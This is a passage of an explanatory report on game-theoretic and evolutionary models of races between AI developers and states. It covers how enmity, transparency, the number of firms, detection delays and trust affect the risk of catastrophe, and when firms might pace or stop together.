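| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, which Armstrong and colleagues call an information hazard, a case where knowing more does harm. Whether it is worse for teams to know only about themselves or about everyone depends on enmity. At e = 0.5, a leader that knows it is half a point ahead has no need to take any risk, but if it can't see its lead, it has to guard against a possible close rival.

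When enmity is high and skill matters a lot, public knowledge of teams' capabilities clearly increases the risk. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 5, the risk is 5% if teams know only their own capability and 19% if they know both. Strong teams take care when they know only their own capability, so a serious risk requires every team to be weak. If capabilities are public, it only requires the two best teams to be close, which is much more likely.

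Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams should share information in some conditions and keep it secret in others, though they admit that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. The percentages are useful for comparing these conditions but not for forecasting, because nobody has measured µ for AI.

### Fewer teams and less enmity

Reducing the number of teams from five to two lowers the risk in every column of the table, and so does halving enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge, and reducing enmity by sharing discoveries, forming joint projects or agreeing on common aims. Enmity may also reflect a disagreement about values, which a merger might not settle.

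More teams can reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and µ is high. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two. If every team knows every capability, going from two teams to five instead raises the risk from about 10% to 22%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore see little use in splitting teams up, since this would help only if the new teams could forget what they knew about each other.

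Enmity (e) in this model measures how much a team loses if a rival wins safely, relative to how much it loses in a disaster, so a worse disaster lowers enmity and therefore the risk. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 0 and a disaster −9. On a scale where a disaster is 0 and a safe win is 1, the rival's safe win is worth 0.9, so e is 0.1. With two teams that know each other's capabilities and µ at 1.5, the risk falls from 52% at full enmity to about 7%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses separate parameters for the winner's advantage and the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium.

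### Testing the assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues model teams that choose their safety levels once, at the same time. They say the teams might reach the same equilibrium gradually, with each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others. But a developer that chooses again with every new AI model could also respond to a rival's restraint by showing restraint too, as firms can in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

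The highest score also wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a version with two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of half a point gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and over 99% when m is 10.

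Luck makes a close race less dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two states that know they are exactly level choose no safety at all. But with the formula above and full enmity, each state balances gain against loss by choosing a safety level of s = 2/m, up to a maximum of 1. That means complete safety when m is 2 and a safety level of 0.25 when m is 8.

Luck also changes how information affects risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when a small lead is highly decisive. Otherwise, the drop in risk when states discover they are far apart, and so compete less, outweighs the rise when they discover they are close. They quote Albert Einstein, who said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

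But a large gap doesn't always make rivals more careful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a state that is behind won't use the technology before catching up if it is weak or only moderately hostile. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a larger gap in that model lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a loser's carelessness harms nobody. That is reasonable if the first AI ends the contest, but several companies may have dangerous systems at once. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more relative to the winner's. Safety is then partly a public good, because taking precautions puts only that state at a disadvantage but benefits both.

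Finally, in the model, each point of safety reduces speed by exactly one point. In practice, some safety work also improves the product, because an AI system that reliably follows instructions is easier both to control and to sell. Halving the speed lost to precautions would have the same effect as doubling µ. With two teams and full enmity, the three risks in the first row of the table would fall from 25% to 0%, from 50% to 15%, and from 52% to 30%. Research that reduces how much precautions slow teams down can therefore reduce the danger even if the teams remain just as hostile.

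### How the number of firms changes the risk

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift some of them from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, each new team brings a new capability, so extra teams can sometimes reduce the risk.

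There is also a critical number of firms, above which firms no longer expect to benefit from achieving AGI but race anyway. An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose a safe win is worth 100 to a firm, a rival's safe win 0 and a disaster −100, and that haste has raised the probability of disaster to 60%. Reaching AGI first then has an expected value of −20 to the firm. If a rival gets there first with the same level of risk, the expected value is −60, so a firm that can't stop its rivals prefers to win.

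Dziuda gives this explanation in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. The article connects it to AI executives who warn of catastrophe while investing billions in development. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm may support regulation out of self-interest, because shared rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

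The critical number also matters for policies that limit computing power. In the model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but in a market with few firms it can also lower the risk of doom, because those firms can put more into safety. Limiting resources in such a market could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

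Gan estimates how much of the laboratories' haste comes from wanting to win and how much from ignoring harm to others. Three racing laboratories would reach AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, as in his earlier scenario. A common rule that served their joint interests would extend this to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Under the common rule, each laboratory counts all the danger its research creates, whereas a racing laboratory counts only its own share of the loss and also improves its chance of winning.

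If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, more than 90% of the difference in catastrophe risk disappears. If he removes the neglected harm to rivals first, the contest accounts for less. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Gan sets the strength of the contest by assuming that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, and a different assumption would change these shares.

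Polborn's earlier paper and his paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda reach opposite conclusions about how the number of competitors affects risk. In the earlier paper, two competitors are more reckless than one, but adding more reduces recklessness. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and the least restricted version determines the risk of catastrophe for everyone. With N equally restrained players, a player's benefit from slightly loosening its restrictions is proportional to (N − 1)/N². This fraction is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest with many players.

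The two results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about who can cause a catastrophe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's carelessness matters only if it wins, so having more rivals lowers the expected harm from that team's carelessness. In Polborn's, a reckless player can destroy everyone even if another player would have won, so as the number of players grows, the benefit of recklessness shrinks but the harm stays high. Whether a merger between two laboratories would make AI safer therefore depends on whether a company in fifth place can cause a global disaster. If it can, having more companies may make each one more cautious, but the risk to everyone still depends on the least cautious company.

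### When a shared catastrophe cancels out

In the models so far, an actor that could cause a disaster has some reason to be careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this reason can disappear when two actors are deciding whether to deploy AGI first. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it, D the loss that each actor suffers in a catastrophe, and π the probability that the AGI is safe. Safety research raises π over time. If the leader takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

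leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether or not an actor leads, so it cancels out, and the actor will prefer to lead whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where an actor that holds back can hope to avoid the destruction.

For example, let π be 0.8 and I be 10. The table gives the lowest value of AGI at which each condition holds.

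| Condition | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The leader expects to gain | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| The two actors together expect to gain | 62.5 | 112.5 |

Tan calls the range between the first two rows the "suicide region". If V is 25 and D is 100, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 20, so each would rather go first. A larger D widens the region because it raises the value at which deployment makes sense without changing the value at which the race begins.

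An actor that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. Tan calls this the saviour premium, equal to D times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If D is 100 and an actor thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance, the premium is 5, and the value at which it would deploy falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If both actors think this way, both deploy sooner, even though at least one is wrong.

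Tan concludes that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led to new rules. That follows if the disaster only persuades people that D is larger. But it might also lower their estimate of π, the probability that AGI is safe, and unlike D, π does not cancel out. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the value at which leading beats following would rise from 12.5 to 20.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs so that they no longer match for the two sides. A penalty of 2D that falls only on a leader whose AGI is unsafe would raise the deployment threshold to the best level for both actors. In the example, the penalty is 200 and the threshold becomes 62.5. Guaranteeing the follower 40% of the prize would have the same effect. Tan acknowledges that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller penalty would still delay deployment.

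The cancellation also depends on the assumption that if one actor waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous AGI. Tan acknowledges that in a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, cooperation can last if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their model describes the period before a race, while his describes a race already under way. Even during a race, an actor may be unsure what its rival will do. In the earlier case, where V is 25 and D is 100, suppose that each actor gets 0 for now if both wait. An actor that deploys loses 10, while one that waits loses 20 if its rival deploys. Waiting is then better if the chance that the rival will also wait is above 50%. If D is 200, an actor loses 30 by deploying and 40 by being second, so waiting is better once that chance is above 25%. As in the stag hunt, a worse catastrophe then makes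 restraint easier, as long as each actor has some reason to believe the other will hold back.

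## Can rivals slow down together, and does it help to see each other's progress?

In the 2013 model of teams that trade safety for speed, each team chooses its level of care once, so it can't slow down in response to a rival slowing down. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh built two models in 2026 in which firms can respond this way. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, from September, a firm can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while in *Racing to Ruin*, from July, it can only stop permanently. No government forces firms to slow down or stop in either model, and they hold back only if they expect to earn more by doing so.

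### A race in which firms can change speed

In the September model, a firm's speed ranges from 0 to 1, and its capability is its speed added up over time, so two units of time at full speed add two units of capability. Safety research advances at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1. Both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only while the leading firm's capability is above the level safety research has reached. The risk can grow with the gap. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the models a firm has already built stay dangerous until safety research catches up.

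A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB).

Here α is the gain from a firm's own progress and β is the loss from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance equally. They discount future profit at rate r.

Suppose the firms are level with each other and with safety research. If they pace, both move at speed g, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β), and no disaster can happen. If they race, their profits grow at the full rate, α − β, but they outrun safety research. Fudenberg and Koh reduce the danger of the race to one number, the effective hazard λ. It is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. Per unit of current profit, the two courses are worth

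pacing: 1/[r − g(α − β)]

racing: 1/[r − (α − β) + λ].

Pacing is worth more when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β), which is the growth that both firms give up by pacing.

A firm that slows down alone gives up more than one whose rival slows down too. If it is slightly ahead and drops to speed g while its rival races regardless, its growth falls by (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if λ exceeds (1 − g)α. These two cutoffs divide the possible races into three regions.

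| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

In the middle region, an agreement or a credible announcement could move both firms from racing to pacing without changing anyone's payoffs. Below the lower cutoff it could not, because each firm would gain by racing whatever the other did. A simpler game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same pattern. Two developers each commit to being safe or unsafe. The only stable outcome is for both to be unsafe when the maximum risk is below about 52%, and for both to be safe when it is above about 92%. In between, both outcomes are stable.

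Fiercer rivalry makes pacing possible at lower levels of danger. If β rises from 1 to 1.8, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1, because at the higher β two racing firms cancel out most of each other's gains. The upper cutoff stays at 1, so the firms may still end up racing.

Faster safety research also favors pacing, though it doesn't always rule out a race. Suppose the risk rises in proportion to the firms' distance above safety. With r at 3 and a slope of about 6.4, the effective hazard is 0.9 when g is 0.5, which puts the firms in the middle region. If g rises to 0.8, the effective hazard falls to about 0.45, because the racing firms pull ahead of safety more slowly. But the cutoffs also fall, to 0.2 and 0.4, so the hazard is now above both and pacing is the only equilibrium. With a slope below 4, racing would still be an equilibrium no matter how close g came to the firms' top speed,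 because each firm would give up very little growth by pacing but would also avoid very little risk.

### What one firm can do alone

When r is 3 and the effective hazard is 0.9, pacing together is worth 1/2.5, or 0.40, and racing is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.345. Both firms would be 16% better off pacing, yet racing is also an equilibrium.

To show why, Fudenberg and Koh give one firm a small lead. Its capability is 0.2, the same as the level of safety research, and its rival's is 0.1. If the leader slows to a speed of 0.5 while the rival keeps racing, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Whether slowing down benefits the leader depends on what the rival does next. The values below are per unit of the leader's initial profit.

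| What the leader does | What happens once the firms are level | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races at once | They never become level | 0.345 |
| Paces until the rival catches up | Both race | 0.340 |
| Paces until the rival catches up | Both pace | 0.370 |

If the leader slows down and its rival will always race, the leader gives up its lead for a brief period of safety and ends up slightly worse off. Slowing down is the leader's best choice if the rival will pace after catching up. The leader can't choose which of the last two rows applies, because that depends on the rival.

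Once both firms are pacing, neither has a reason to break away. In this equilibrium a firm that falls behind always races to catch up, so breaking away would start a race worth 0.345 to the firm that did it, instead of the 0.40 it gets from pacing. The rule disadvantages the leader, which must let its rival draw level. It also fails when the firms are level but well above safety. They race then because waiting would mean a long period of danger without growth.

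Firms that remember each other's past behavior can also enforce pacing. Both pace until one departs from the plan, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that this can hold exactly when each firm prefers both pacing to both racing at every capability level they will reach. The result allows the firms' profits to differ, so whether pacing is possible depends on the firm with the weakest reason to pace. It also assumes that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Above that level, a firm might prefer slowing down to carrying out its threat to race, but pacing then doesn't need a threat.

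The most profitable form of cooperation for the firms is not always the safest. When firms are patient enough and the hazard is moderate (r + λ below α), both can earn more by taking turns to develop at risk than by pacing. In the worked case they are too impatient, because r is 3 and α is 2. Where taking turns does pay more, agreement between firms may not be enough to ensure safety, because they would agree on the plan that maximizes their joint profits, and the model includes no losses to anyone else. If firms cared about those losses, pacing would be easier to sustain.

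### Models kept inside the company

In the analysis so far, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. But companies train and use AI systems internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between building a capability and deploying it. In their model, a capability is invisible to the rival, earns nothing and creates no risk until it is deployed.

A firm can now race in secret for L units of time while its rival keeps pacing. When the rival finds out and starts racing, the secret racer has a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can never close because both firms then move at top speed.

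Let the hazard be a constant 0.9 whenever the leading firm's deployed capability is above safety, and keep the other numbers. Leaving out the profits that the firms' earlier work has already fixed, a secret race is worth

(1 − x)/2.4 + x/2.9, where x = e^(−2.4L).

With no lag, cheating is worth 0.345 to a firm, the same as an ordinary race. With a lag of 0.25 it is worth 0.377, still less than the 0.40 from pacing. The two are equal at a lag of about 0.61, and with any longer lag each firm would rather cheat. The longest lag at which pacing can hold shrinks quickly as the hazard falls, to only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff of 1, pacing can hold at any lag.

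A firm can therefore benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress, because that gives its rival a reason to keep pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the company, such as staff from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. The evaluators would shorten the lag without requiring the company to release anything.

The assumption that hidden models are harmless is doubtful, and METR itself published an assessment in May 2026 of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If a hidden model can cause a disaster, a secret racer faces that danger before it earns anything from its new capability, which makes cheating less attractive. The tolerable lag would then be longer than these figures, but the public would also face a danger it couldn't see.

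### When stopping is final

In the July model, the two firms no longer choose their speed. Each advances at full speed until it stops, and it can never resume. The danger comes only from advancing the technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

When firms can observe each other's progress perfectly, Fudenberg and Koh find an upper and a lower limit on how far the technology goes. The upper limit is the point at which a firm would stop even if it thought its rival was about to stand still. This is where the risk from a little more progress begins to outweigh the growth in profit. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started, much as a monopolist would.

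The upper limit holds because each firm can see the other stop. If both have reached the limit and one stops, the other sees this and stops too, because it has nothing to gain from going on alone. The first firm knows this, so it can stop safely. The same reasoning works with more than two firms, as long as each can see every other firm stop.

In one of the paper's examples, the firms divide a market according to how advanced their technology is. When they are level, progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from a better product and 0.5 from taking market share. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. The upper limit is about 3.5 units of time, when the hazard reaches 0.8. The lower limit is about 1.9, because a firm far ahead of its rival has less of the market left to win. If the firms always split the market evenly, whatever their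 technology, both limits would be about 1.0. Competition for market share therefore more than triples how far the technology can go, even though both firms see everything and neither makes a mistake.

The upper limit may fail if firms learn of a stop only after a delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, both firms would stop at once if they could see each other perfectly. With α at 0.5, β at 0.25, r at 0.1 and a constant hazard of 1, stopping together is worth 10 per unit of current profit and racing forever is worth 1.18. A firm that stops gets 0.74 if its rival never notices. If rivals take more than 15 units of time on average to notice a stop, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain.

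The race would end in disaster after one unit on average, so with an average delay of 15 units, the rival has only a one in 16 chance of noticing before disaster strikes. That chance is still enough to make stopping alone as good as racing, because stopping together is worth so much more. Less dangerous technology would need faster detection. At a hazard of 0.6, the average delay could be no more than seven units.

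If detection is faster than this threshold, both firms in the example always stop eventually. But each would like the other to stop first, because the firm that stops second gains a little more technology, so both may go on too long. Faster detection leaves less to gain by waiting, and the expected overshoot falls roughly in proportion to the average detection delay.

### Three levels of trust

Delay is worse when a firm doubts that its rival would respond at all. Fudenberg and Koh add a chance that each firm is "crazy" and will never stop. Trust is then the probability, p, that the rival is rational and would stop if the firm did.

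When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, because if one firm stops, its rival is too unlikely to follow. When trust is moderate, rational firms may both stop immediately, or they may race forever. When trust is high, a firm is willing to stop first, which limits the probability that two rational firms race forever to at most (ℓ*/ℓ)², where ℓ is the odds p/(1 − p) and ℓ* is the odds at which a firm becomes willing to stop first.

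Whether faster detection helps depends on the level of trust. It makes a firm more willing to stop first, because a rational rival will respond sooner. But it can also undermine a plan to stop together at an agreed date. Each firm is tempted to keep going until it has seen the other stop, and faster detection strengthens that temptation by shortening the wait.

The table uses the same numbers as before and supposes that each firm is 8.3% sure its rival is rational.

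| Average delay before a stop is noticed | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Result when trust is 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30% | Stopping at once and racing forever are both possible |
| 1 | 12% | 11% | Both race forever |
| 0.5 | 18% | 7.9% | A firm is willing to stop first |

If the delay falls from 4 to 1, the firms can no longer stop together, and neither is yet willing to stop first. At this level of trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster when the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3. Even at 0.5 the improvement is small, because the formula only guarantees that the probability of two rational firms racing forever is at most 90%. With trust at 50%, the same delay puts that probability below 1%. If trust is below about 4.7%, no speed of detection makes a firm willing to stop first.

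These firms need little trust in each other because racing is so disastrous in this example. The percentages would be higher for a milder danger, so they don't show how much trust real companies or governments need. The advice about the two ways of stopping could still apply. A partial improvement in monitoring might weaken a plan to stop on an agreed date, but it makes the decision easier for a rival that is prepared to stop first.

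This danger from better monitoring arises only when stopping is permanent. In the July model, a firm that has stopped can't start again if it finds its rival still racing, so the rival can watch and wait without fear of punishment. In the September model, a firm can resume at any time, and quicker detection strengthens its threat to do so. AI developers can usually restart a training run, so the September model is the better guide to a temporary slowdown. The July model fits irreversible steps, such as dismantling a data center or losing a research team.

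### Knowing where a rival stands and what it is doing

The finding that transparency helps firms pace seems to conflict with the 2013 model, in which teams took more risk when they knew more about each other's capabilities. The contrast is clearest when two rivals know they are exactly level. In the 2013 model they abandon all precautions, but in the September model two firms are in the best position to pace when they are level with each other and with safety research.

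The models differ in what competitors can do with the information. A team in the 2013 model that learns a rival is close has no way to offer to hold back if the rival does too. The firms in the September model see each other's conduct continually and can respond, so a firm that is tempted to pull ahead knows that its rival will notice and race too.

Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose rivals also choose their safety once, find that a race is always at least as safe when rivals know no one's capability, even their own, as when each knows only its own. In their illustration, openness about rivals becomes more dangerous than secrecy when m, which measures how decisive a lead is, passes 6. At m = 6, a lead of half a point wins about 95% of the time. Openness does little harm at the extreme where the higher score always wins. For the same capabilities and enmity, the 2013 model's formulas put the risk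 there at about 49% under both openness and secrecy.

They illustrate the model with four historical cases.

| | Rival believed to be close | Rival believed to be far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities kept private | South Africa's nuclear program: low risk | Missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In the missile race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. When it learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. In the space race, by contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 was public proof of Soviet progress. The United States, which had been giving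 its satellite program low priority, launched its own satellite four months later.

South Africa built its nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Most countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty could see that they were far behind the nuclear powers and chose not to compete.

These cases show how the mechanism might work, but they don't test it, because the researchers chose a case to fit each combination. The missile race fits awkwardly, since the large Soviet lead existed only in American estimates. Whether accurate information would have calmed the United States depends on whether it would have seen itself as safely ahead or in a close race.

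An agreement to limit the pace of AI development therefore depends more on knowing whether each company is complying than on knowing who is ahead. The two are hard to separate, because an evaluator has to measure a company's best internal model to check whether it has exceeded the agreed pace. But the evaluator could report only whether the company kept to the limit, not the model's score. If it did keep to the limit, a rival would learn that it can safely continue to hold back, without learning how little extra speed it would need to take the lead.

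### Two firms, a known hazard and a fixed rate of safety research

Both models are about two firms. The argument for stopping at the upper limit also applies to more than two, but trust is harder to establish, because a firm that needs all its rivals to stop must be more confident in each one. Pacing would also be harder for a leader with several followers, all of which would race until they caught up.

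Another limit is the assumption that firms know how dangerous the technology is and how far safety research has come. A version of the September model in years, with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. It assumes that racing doubles a firm's own profit every year, a racing rival cuts it by 45% a year, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. With a discount rate of 10%, the cutoffs are hazards of about 0.047 and 0.35 a year, or roughly a 5% and a 29% chance of disaster in each year of racing. At a hazard of 0.05, pacing holds only if firms reveal new capabilities within about 1.8 months. At 0.1, they could hide them for more than two and a half years without ending the pacing. AI experts' estimates of the danger differ by much more than a factor of two, so experts who accept the model could still disagree about whether a given amount of secrecy would ruin an agreement.

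Rivals can also be uncertain about the technology. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a leading country and a lagging one that don't know exactly what capability superintelligence requires. Neither can be sure of winning, whereas a confident leader that knew the threshold precisely might decide to race because the outcome would be clear. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't face this uncertainty because they have no threshold to reach, and their profits grow as they advance.

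The two models also disagree about whether AI remains dangerous after development stops, and the answer can reverse the effect of risk. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version of the July model in which the danger persists. A firm then stops when its gain from further progress is no more than

λ′/(r + λ),

where λ is the current hazard and λ′ is how fast the hazard grows with further progress. Take a firm with a gain of 0.2 and a discount rate of 0.1, facing a hazard of 0.1 that grows at 0.05. The expression equals 0.25, so the firm stops. If the hazard were 0.4 and growing at the same rate, the expression would be 0.1, and the firm would continue. It already expects to lose most of its future, so it has less reason to avoid a little extra risk. A warning that AI is already very dangerous could then make a firm less careful, while a warning that the next model would be much more dangerous than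 the last could make it stop.

Finally, nobody in the September model chooses how fast safety research advances. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats this as a decision about how to divide computing power among safety research, capabilities research and serving customers. One of its fixed rules gives safety about 15% of the computing power, taken from the share that would otherwise serve customers. The paper also allows for uncertainty about how productive safety work is, how well its lessons carry over to stronger models, and how much it helps developers build more capable ones.

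If firms could choose g, they would face a second cooperation problem. In the worked case, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the value of pacing from 0.40 to about 0.45 for both firms, whichever one pays for the research, so each would prefer that the other pay. A race could make this worse by diverting computing power from the research that lets firms move faster safely.

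## How does safe or unsafe conduct spread among many developers?

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model foresee all the consequences of their choices. A start-up in a crowded market can't do that, and may instead copy companies that seem to be doing well, as actors do in evolutionary game theory. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) recounts how John Maynard Smith and George Price started the field in 1973 with a mathematical account of contests between animals. Among animals, a strategy spreads if it leads to more offspring, and copying plays that role among companies.

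### The copying rule

In the usual version of the rule, a developer A compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen developer B. If their payoffs are f_A and f_B, A adopts B's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

The number β sets how much the difference in earnings affects whether A copies a rival. At β = 0, A copies rivals half the time, whatever they earn. At β = 0.1, A has a 73% chance of copying a rival that earns 10 more than it does, and a 95% chance of copying one that earns 30 more. It also has a 27% chance of copying a rival that earns 10 less, so the rule allows for mistakes. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random, which can bring back a strategy that has died out.

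### A race of many rounds

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, applied the rule to a race that takes W rounds of safe work. In each round, a developer works either safely, which costs c and moves it forward one step, or unsafely, which costs nothing extra and moves it forward s steps (s > 1). Whoever finishes first takes a prize B, and developers that finish together share it. In every round the developers also divide a smaller market income, b, in proportion to their speed.

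A developer that works unsafely takes two risks. In each round, others may find out, and the developer then loses its income for that round. It may also suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned. The probability of disaster is p if it always works unsafely, and half that if it works unsafely half the time.

The population consists of 100 virtual developers that race in pairs. Some always act safely and some always act unsafely. Others are conditionally safe, meaning they start safely and then copy their rival's conduct from the previous round.

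In the main example, B is 10,000, W is 100, b is 4 and c is 1. The prize is worth 100 a round, far more than the market income, so we can ignore that income for now. Two safe developers finish together and get 50 a round each. With s at 1.5, an unsafe developer racing a safe one wins the whole prize in two thirds of the time, which is worth 150 a round, and the safe developer gets nothing. Two unsafe developers get 75 a round each. The unsafe payoffs are then multiplied by 1 − p to account for the risk of disaster.

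| Probability of disaster | Both safe: each gets | Unsafe against safe: unsafe gets | Both unsafe: each gets | Copying favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 | Unsafe work |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 30 | Unsafe work |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 22.5 | Unsafe work |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 7.5 | Safe work |

### Three regions

Developers as a group do better when all are safe than when all are unsafe if 50 is more than 75(1 − p). For any s, the condition is

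p > 1 − 1/s,

or 33% when s is 1.5.

Copying can still spread unsafe conduct. Suppose p is 60%, and one of 100 safe developers turns unsafe. It earns 60 while the others average about 49.5, so at β = 0.1 a safe developer that compares itself with the unsafe one copies it 74% of the time. When half the developers are unsafe, the unsafe ones earn about 45 and the safe ones about 25. Once everyone has switched, each earns 30, down from 50 when all were safe. A developer that then returned to safety would earn nothing, so others would be unlikely to copy it.

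To find where copying starts to favor safety, the modellers compare two events. In one, a single safe developer turns a wholly unsafe field safe. In the other, a single unsafe developer turns a wholly safe field unsafe. On the way, either field passes through every mixture of the two strategies, so what counts is the average advantage over all of them. In a large field, this is the same as the advantage against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safety then has the edge if 50 + 0 is more than (1 − p)(150 + 75), and in general if

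p > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5, the threshold is 78%. The two formulas divide short races into three regions. Below 33%, in what Han and colleagues call the innovation zone, unsafe work spreads and pays developers best. Above 78%, in the compliance zone, safe work spreads and pays best. Between the two, in the dilemma zone, developers would all earn more by working safely, but copying one another leads them to work unsafely.

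The dilemma zone contains two of the games already described. Up to a risk of 67%, it is a prisoner's dilemma, because an unsafe developer earns more than 50 against a safe rival. Between 67% and 78%, it is a stag hunt in which a wholly safe field is more fragile than a wholly unsafe one. At a risk of 70%, safe developers earn more than unsafe ones only if over about 82% of the field is safe. At 90%, that threshold falls to 18%, so a small group of safe developers can lead the rest to adopt safe conduct.

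Cutting corners also becomes more attractive when more than two developers compete in each race. With N teams in a race, the lower threshold stays where it is and the upper one becomes

1 − 1/(N × H_N × s),

where H_N is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/N. Five teams raise it from 78% to 94%. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, and in a short race that team beats all the safe ones.

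### Why answering in kind fails in a short race

Conditional safety leaves both thresholds unchanged, although in other repeated games a player that starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent often does well. A conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe one falls behind in the first round, and from then on the two move at the same speed, so the unsafe developer finishes slightly ahead and takes the entire prize. In their research agenda, Han and colleagues had reported the same problem in early results and concluded that reciprocity would not be enough, so measures to control speed might be needed.

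This result depends on the race ending with a prize only for the leader. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can enforce restraint by threatening to race, because a small lead brings only a little extra profit and the contest continues. In Han and colleagues' model, a one-step lead after 100 rounds is worth as much as a 30-step lead. If luck could overturn a small lead in that model, or second place were worth something, a conditional developer would lose less by starting safely.

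A developer can also start unsafely and then copy its rival, a strategy that *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds to a related model. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the most common strategy in a reconstruction of that model depends on the maximum risk. At 10%, it is to be always unsafe; at 60%, to start unsafely and then copy; and at 90%, to be conditionally safe. Reciprocal developers can therefore do well in a race, but at moderate risk they begin by acting unsafely.

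### When the same rule helps and when it harms

With s at 1.5 and a 60% risk of disaster, a fully enforced ban on unsafe work would raise each developer's payoff from 30 to 50. At a 20% risk, the ban would lower the payoff from 60 to 50. At a 90% risk, it would change little, because copying already favors safety. Han and colleagues therefore advise regulators to find out which region a race is in before they act.

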